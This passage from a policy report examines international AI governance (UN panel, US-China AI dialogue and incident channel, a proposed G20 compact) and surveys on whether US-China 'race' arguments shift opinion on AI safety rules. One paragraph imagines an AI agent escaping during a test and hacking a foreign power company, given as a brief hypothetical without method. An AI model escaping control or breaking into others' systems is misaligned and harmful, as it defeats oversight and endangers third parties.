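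A UN scientific panel of 40 experts presented its first report there, warning that by the time evidence of a danger is clear, it may be too late to act. The panel also found that the length of tasks AI agents can handle was doubling every four to seven months, while reliable ways of controlling the agents lagged behind. The panel's chairs made no policy recommendations because they feared this would politicise its evidence. The Dialogue is due to meet again in New York in May 2027 but has no mandate to continue after that.

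None of these three efforts has produced a commitment on catastrophic risk that binds a developer or a government. The Chinese and American bodies compete for members by offering benefits such as computing power, models or investment. Safety duties offer little to a country with no frontier developer, because they would apply to nobody on its territory. Such a country might want American and Chinese developers to have these duties, but neither superpower is competing to accept them.

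### Washington and Beijing begin to talk

The United States and China came closer to an agreement on AI risks by talking directly. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The National Security Commission on AI had proposed such a commitment three years earlier, as part of its plan for competing with China. The commitment is only a political statement, and it does not address terrorists' use of chatbots. But it does address a catastrophic risk, and the rivalry between the two countries made it worthwhile.

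The U.S. and China resumed talks on AI in September 2026, under Trump. In *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, Roytburg (2026) noted that Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails at the time. She called the meeting the two countries' first AI dialogue, though Biden's officials had discussed AI with Chinese officials in Geneva in 2024.

Xi visited Washington later that week. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and a channel for the two governments to contact each other about AI incidents. China's State Council announced the same two measures but called the technology AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments. The next exchange was due by November. On 11 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries had launched the dialogue, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's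 *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

An incident channel could prevent a serious misunderstanding. If an American company's AI agent escaped during a test and broke into the computers of a Chinese power company, Chinese officials might take this for an attack by the American government and retaliate. With a channel, American officials could explain what had happened and help stop the agent. The breaches that American companies had disclosed that summer made such an incident a realistic concern.

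The channel does nothing to prevent the escape. Neither government promised to test models, make companies report incidents or stop a dangerous release. The channel also helps only if each side believes the other's explanation, and a government that had used AI for a real attack could claim the attack was an accident.

The agreement is still evidence against the idea that a government that talks of dominance cannot cooperate with its rival. The trade relationship may have contributed more to the agreement than any change of mind about AI. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) describes a summit with few breakthroughs, where the two governments also agreed on coal purchases, lower tariffs on some goods and two pandas for an American zoo. Xi said there that AI must develop under human control, while Trump had repeatedly dismissed the idea that it could threaten humanity.

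### The proposed Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), published by his office, Burnham warned that AI might soon begin to improve itself without human direction. He wants to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

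If governments adopted all of this, it would be the most ambitious summit text on loss of control so far. The disclosure and independent checks would also go beyond the US-China channel, which only lets governments talk once something has gone wrong. But G20 declarations are not binding, and because the G20 works by consensus, the United States or China could block the compact or insist on weaker wording. Britain's record is another reason for caution, since it has still not passed the AI law that Twycross said it intended to bring forward.

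Burnham's case for the compact is based on a danger all countries share. The compact is therefore a poor example of rivalry producing safety rules, though Britain would gain influence by hosting it.

### New hosts and more members

The simplest explanation for the change between Bletchley and New Delhi is that different countries ran the meetings and many more people attended. Britain invited about 100 people to discuss frontier AI. France invited more than 1,000, from over 100 countries, and wanted them to invest. President Macron announced €109 billion in commitments. India then organised a summit on how AI could aid development.

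The dates support this explanation. The Seoul texts of May 2024 already call the next meeting the "AI Action Summit", so France had chosen its theme at least eight months before Trump returned to office and DeepSeek released R1. Vance's speech came at the end of the process, so it cannot have caused the change of agenda.

Most governments also care more about getting AI than about containing it. In the consultations before the UN's Global Dialogue, which drew over 1,500 written submissions, governments were the only group to rank building up countries' AI capacity first. Most other groups ranked safety first. The uneven distribution of computing power helps explain the governments' choice. According to the UN panel's report, the United States and China together have about 90 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers. Governments of countries with almost none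 have more immediate problems than a model escaping from a foreign laboratory.

Wider membership is not a complete explanation, though. In Seoul, the 27 countries in the ministers' group named weapons and loss of control, while the ten in the leaders' group did not. Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya and Rwanda accepted the word "catastrophic" at Bletchley, and 26 of the 28 countries that signed there are also on the New Delhi list. These governments could still have agreed on catastrophic risk, but France and India did not make it the purpose of their summits.

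The hosts' aims therefore explain more than the number of members does. Competition played some part in those aims, since Macron used his summit to present France as Europe's AI leader and attract investors. But France was competing for money and status, mostly with other European countries, and would have had reason to do so even without a contest between the United States and China.

The rivalry between the United States and China may matter more for what happens next. A new summit host can put catastrophic risk back on the agenda, as Burnham is trying to do, but the countries with the leading developers have to agree before any promise can change how those developers behave. So far the United States has accepted voluntary texts and an incident channel, and China has endorsed general calls for safety, but neither has offered the other limits on its own companies.

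## Whether the race argument changes opinion

If talk of an AI race shapes laws, it must influence either the officials who write them or the voters those officials want to please. Researchers have three kinds of evidence on this. In a framing experiment, they show different messages to randomly assigned groups and then ask everyone the same questions, so any difference between the groups' answers that is too large to be chance comes from the messages. In a forced-choice survey, people choose between two things they may both want, such as safety and speed. An ordinary poll asks about one thing at a time.

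Only a framing experiment can show that an argument changed people's minds, but most of the evidence on AI comes from forced-choice questions and ordinary polls.

### Arms-race messages in 2019

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe published an early framing experiment on the AI race in 2019. According to GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, they told all their American respondents that leading analysts saw an AI arms race beginning between the United States and China. Some respondents then read one of three short news articles. In one, a senior security official said America should invest heavily to stay ahead. In another, Elon Musk warned that the race could lead to a catastrophic war. The third carried the same warning but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

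Respondents then said how far they agreed with two statements. One was that America should invest more in military AI to keep up with China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that America should work hard to cooperate with China, for example on common safety standards, even if it had to give up some advantages.

The articles mostly had little effect. The call to stay ahead did not noticeably increase support for military investment or reduce support for cooperation. The one exception was Musk's warning, which lowered agreement with military investment by 27 percent.

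That exception could be a fluke. With three articles and two statements, there were six effects to test. If no article had any real effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the usual 5 percent level would be 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26 percent. Hawking's article gave the same warning about war but had no similar effect, so either it mattered who gave the warning or the result was partly luck.

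The experiment is also a weak test of whether the race argument changes opinion. The comparison group had read about the arms race too, so Zhang and Dafoe could measure only the effect of an extra article. They asked about military spending and cooperation rather than safety rules for American companies, and they asked years before ChatGPT was released.

### Safety against innovation in seven countries

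The largest recent study is a survey reported by Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025, they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Each person had to choose one proposal from each of nine pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI, with three pairs each for the workplace, policing and warfare. The proposals differed in their purpose (protecting people's safety or strengthening innovation), in who would write the rules (governments or technology firms), and in whether the rules would be national or international. The researchers combined these features at random to measure how much each one added to a proposal's appeal.

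People chose safety proposals about 12 percentage points more often than innovation proposals. The other two features mattered much less, with people favouring governments and international rules by about 3 points each.

The 12-point figure understates the preference for safety. In about 43 percent of pairs, both proposals had the same purpose, so the choice could not show a preference for safety or innovation. In the other 57 percent, the gap was about 12.5 ÷ 0.57, or 22 points, so respondents chose the safety proposal roughly 61 percent of the time.

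| Country | Safety's advantage over innovation, in points | Average agreement that AI needs regulation, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | 22.2 | 5.54 |
| Germany | 21.0 | 5.30 |
| United States | 16.8 | 5.40 |
| South Africa | 14.2 | 5.07 |
| Brazil | 9.3 | 5.28 |
| India | 3.0 | 4.77 |
| China | 1.3 | 5.59 |

Chinese respondents were the most likely to want AI regulated but barely preferred safety to innovation. Their 1.3-point gap was not statistically significant, and India's also fell just short of significance. Both gaps were significant without the survey weights, which correct for under-represented groups such as people with little schooling. Support for regulation is therefore a poor guide to what people want the rules to do. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in China and India care more about technology-driven growth. Chinese respondents were also unusually optimistic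 about AI, and across the whole survey, people who saw AI as less risky had a weaker preference for safety.

Lundgren and Tallberg also compared elites, defined as people with high education, high income, and a professional or managerial job, with respondents who had none of these characteristics. Safety's advantage was 8.5 points smaller among the 1,632 elites than among the 6,446 people in the other group. But the elites had a stronger preference for rules written by governments rather than companies, which does not fit a simple desire for deregulation.

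The mix of countries in the sample may explain part of this difference. About 48 percent of the Indian respondents and 35 percent of the Chinese had high incomes by their country's standards, compared with 13 percent of the Americans. The elite group therefore probably included many people from the two countries where respondents overall had the weakest preference for safety. The comparison was also exploratory, and results for managers and professionals may not apply to legislators.

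Lundgren and Tallberg randomised the features of the proposals but gave everyone the same balanced introductions, so they did not test the race argument. The introduction on warfare came closest to it, since it mentioned battlefield advantages and concern about arms races. Safety's advantage for warfare was 13.7 points, slightly more than for the workplace or policing. Thinking about war evidently did not make people give up on safety, but a one-sided speech about losing to China might have a different effect.

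### Choices that mention China

American pollsters have asked about the trade-off more directly. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports two surveys by Swartz's polling company, Change Research. In March 2025, a majority of 2,299 registered voters preferred stricter AI rules at home even if they made American companies less competitive globally. In April 2026, a majority of 2,702 preferred stricter rules even if America might lose its lead in AI to China.

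In 2025, a majority supported strict rules, including most Republicans. For 2026, Swartz says only that more Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it. Naming China might have weakened Republican support, but the surveys were a year apart and the questions differed in other ways. To test this, Change Research would have had to ask each question to a random half of the same sample.

Other forced choices gave even larger majorities. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reports a Gallup survey in which 80 percent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9 percent put speed first. In a Fox News poll, about eight in ten voters wanted a careful approach to manage the risks, and two in ten wanted rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*).

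These majorities are larger than the one in Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, where the same calculation implies that US respondents would choose safety in about 65 percent of direct comparisons. The wording probably explains some of the difference. "Careful" sounds sensible to almost anyone, and it can describe anything from a voluntary test to a ban. Lundgren and Tallberg's respondents also had to weigh other features of each proposal, and about 39 percent failed a question that checked whether they were reading closely. Preferences were slightly stronger among those who passed.

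Pollsters can tilt the choice further by how they describe the options. In a June 2024 poll, the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for caution, described the careful approach as preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against America, and the alternative as moving as fast as possible to get extremely powerful AI first. TIME reported that 75 percent of both Democrats and Republicans chose the careful approach. Because that approach was presented as protection against foreign adversaries, a voter who feared China had a reason to choose either answer.

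Poll answers also depend on the alternatives offered. AIPI's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between several pairs of policies for the most advanced AI. Sixty-three percent chose an outright ban over no regulation, but 66 percent chose mandatory safety standards over a ban. Reported alone, the first result would suggest that Americans want to ban advanced AI, when most of them prefer to regulate it.

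### How people can want both

Ordinary polls seem to support the opposite conclusion. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 Americans that spring. Asked to rate the importance of American leadership in AI from 0 to 10, 37 percent chose 10 and 72 percent chose 6 or higher. The results were almost identical when RAND asked how concerned people would be if China led. RAND concluded that the public appears to agree that winning the race should be a top national priority.

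The word "top" overstates what people said, because RAND did not ask them to rank leadership against anything else. A person could give leadership, safety, jobs and clean air a 9 each.

Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults in which 43 percent called leadership extremely or very important, 34 percent somewhat important, and 22 percent not too or not at all important. The 43 percent is well below RAND's 72 percent, but including those who answered "somewhat" raises it to 77 percent. The two surveys may therefore have found similar opinions but used different thresholds for counting leadership as important.

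Republicans and older people were more likely to consider leadership important. In Pew's survey, 54 percent of Republicans called it extremely or very important, compared with 34 percent of Democrats. The figure was 56 percent among people aged 65 and over and 26 percent among those under 30.

Suppose a voter rates American leadership 8 out of 10 and strict safety rules 9 out of 10. RAND would count her among the 72 percent who care about leading, and Change Research would count her in the majority for strict rules. Her answers are consistent and don't show a change of mind, because she would most like to have both. A pollster can learn which matters more to her only by making her choose.

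In the March 2025 survey, a majority of respondents who preferred strict rules at home also favoured keeping America's lead and slowing China's development of AI. Similarly, Zhang and Dafoe found in 2019 that support for military investment and support for cooperation were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.05.

A voter may also choose strict rules because she doubts they would make America lose its lead. Politicians who invoke the race usually have to persuade people that a rule would slow American companies enough to matter. People answering a forced-choice question are supposed to assume this, or at least accept that it might happen, but they may not believe it. The majorities for strict rules therefore include both people who would give up the lead and people who expect America to keep it.

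This makes the race argument harder to use than polls on leadership suggest. Many voters already care about leading, and Pew found that 36 percent of Americans thought China was ahead in AI, while 12 percent thought America was. More speeches about the danger of losing would only repeat what these voters already believe. To turn them against a safety rule, a politician would have to convince them that the rule itself would make America lose.

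### What gets legislators' attention

Legislators' opinions may matter more than voters'. In late 2021, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with a think tank to email about 7,300 state legislators, randomly varying the message (Schiff and Schiff, 2024, *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important*). Some legislators received a story, such as one about growing competition between America and China or one about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. Others received factual information with a fact sheet, or only some background on the think tank. The researchers recorded who clicked on a link, registered for an online seminar, or attended it.

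The full study, *Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting*, found that stories increased engagement by 34 percent and expert information increased it by 28 percent, compared with the background message. These are relative increases, so if 100 legislators had responded to the background message, about 134 would have responded to a story. Messages about competition worked no better than messages about ethics in either party.

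This is the best experimental evidence on officials, and it counts against the idea that they listen only when someone mentions China. But a click shows interest and doesn't establish agreement, since a legislator might open an email about China and then vote for a strict safety law, or open it to argue against it.

*How New Issues Become Polarized*, by the same researchers (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff), reports answers from 129 state legislators surveyed in late 2021 and early 2022. Asked to choose between two views, 73 percent said AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern that innovators should take more seriously, rather than that AI's benefits for innovation were tremendous and its risks would not be too difficult to address. Among Democrats, 76 percent chose the first view, as did 70 percent of Republicans. About 65 percent of all the legislators wanted to start regulating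 immediately.

Democratic and Republican legislators disagreed more about how to regulate. Among Democrats, 67 percent favored formal government regulation, compared with only 38 percent of Republicans, most of whom preferred softer oversight. So legislators can share a concern about risk and still disagree about whether rules should be binding. Only about 2 percent of invited legislators responded, and those who answer a survey about AI may worry about it more than their colleagues do.

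Support for regulation also grew among local officials after ChatGPT appeared. In *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found that 56 percent wanted AI regulated in spring 2022 and 74 percent a year later. Among Republicans, the figure rose from 43 to 68 percent. The release of ChatGPT, which officials could try for themselves, is a likely cause, though Hatz and colleagues cannot rule out others. None of these studies found a comparable shift after a message about China. But 52 percent of the local officials felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, which might make it easier for lobbyists to persuade them with a simple story.

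The race with other countries was a minority theme in Congress's discussion of AI before it became the dominant one. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, collected 1,477 tweets about AI from members of Congress between 2017 and 2019. About 13 percent used the language of international competition, while 28 percent discussed innovation and 28 percent discussed ethics.

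Schiff also used nearly 5 million tweets to test whether politicians followed the public. When people talked more about AI, members of Congress later did too, but only about AI in general and the economy, not about ethics. If that pattern persists, a large majority for safety rules in the polls may put little pressure on legislators.

### Belief or justification

A legislator who cites the race argument may have been persuaded by it, or she may be using it as a respectable reason for something she already wanted. Researchers cannot easily tell which from interviews. Samm Sacks's remark that the word "China" gets things done in Washington would be true in either case.

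The conclusions politicians draw from the race are more informative. An argument that persuades people should sometimes lead them to conclusions they did not want. Instead, some politicians seem to have used the race argument to justify causes they probably favoured already, such as coal. Roll Call reports that Representative Brett Guthrie even used China's high-speed railways to argue for faster broadband permits.

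Support for chip controls looks more like persuasion, because Republicans who back compulsory location checks on advanced chips are accepting a new burden on American companies despite their party's usual dislike of regulation. Senator Ted Cruz's case is less clear. He warned in 2016 that America could lose its lead in AI to China or Russia, a year before China published its national plan. This suggests that he did not invent the argument in 2025 to support the moratorium on state AI laws, but it doesn't show whether his fear of China or his preference for light regulation came first. The 99–1 vote against that moratorium is also weak evidence, because the senators had mixed motives.

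A justification can still affect the law if it helps legislators defend an unpopular vote, but it is uncertain how much the race argument helps. Dan Cassino, who runs the Fairleigh Dickinson University poll, told Roll Call that the race with China might make data centres more acceptable to Republicans. But he noted that politicians had recently asked voters to accept higher energy prices for national security during the war in Iran, and that voters "by and large aren't buying that". In a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 49 percent of Americans opposed new data centres in their area and 21 percent supported them. The race argument may therefore be as unpersuasive to voters on industrial policy as it is on weaker safety rules.

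### The missing experiment

None of these studies randomly assigned people to read a race message and then asked about specific controls on catastrophic risk. An experiment that did so would need to separate the claim that China is close behind from the claim that safety rules would make America lose its lead, since politicians usually make the two together. One group would read neither claim, one would read only the first, one only the second, and one both.

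Everyone would then say whether they supported compulsory tests for biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control; a duty to report incidents; a power to stop a release; and subsidies for data centres. If the messages reduced support for every test and increased support for subsidies, the result would fit displacement. If they reduced support for tests for loss of control but not for cyberattacks, it would fit narrowing. Support for tests might also rise, as the more hopeful view of rivalry predicts.

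Such an experiment would be fairly easy to run on voters. With 2,000 people in each of two groups, researchers would have a good chance of detecting a difference of 4 or 5 percentage points. It would be harder to run on legislators. If 129 of them answered again and the researchers split them into two groups, the difference would probably have to be at least about 25 points to be detected. It would be better to send randomly chosen briefings to thousands of legislative offices, as Schiff and Schiff did, and then track which bills the recipients sponsored and how they voted.

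Even then, the comparison group would be legislators who had been hearing about the race for years. If the briefings had no effect, the argument might never have worked, or it might already have persuaded everyone it could.
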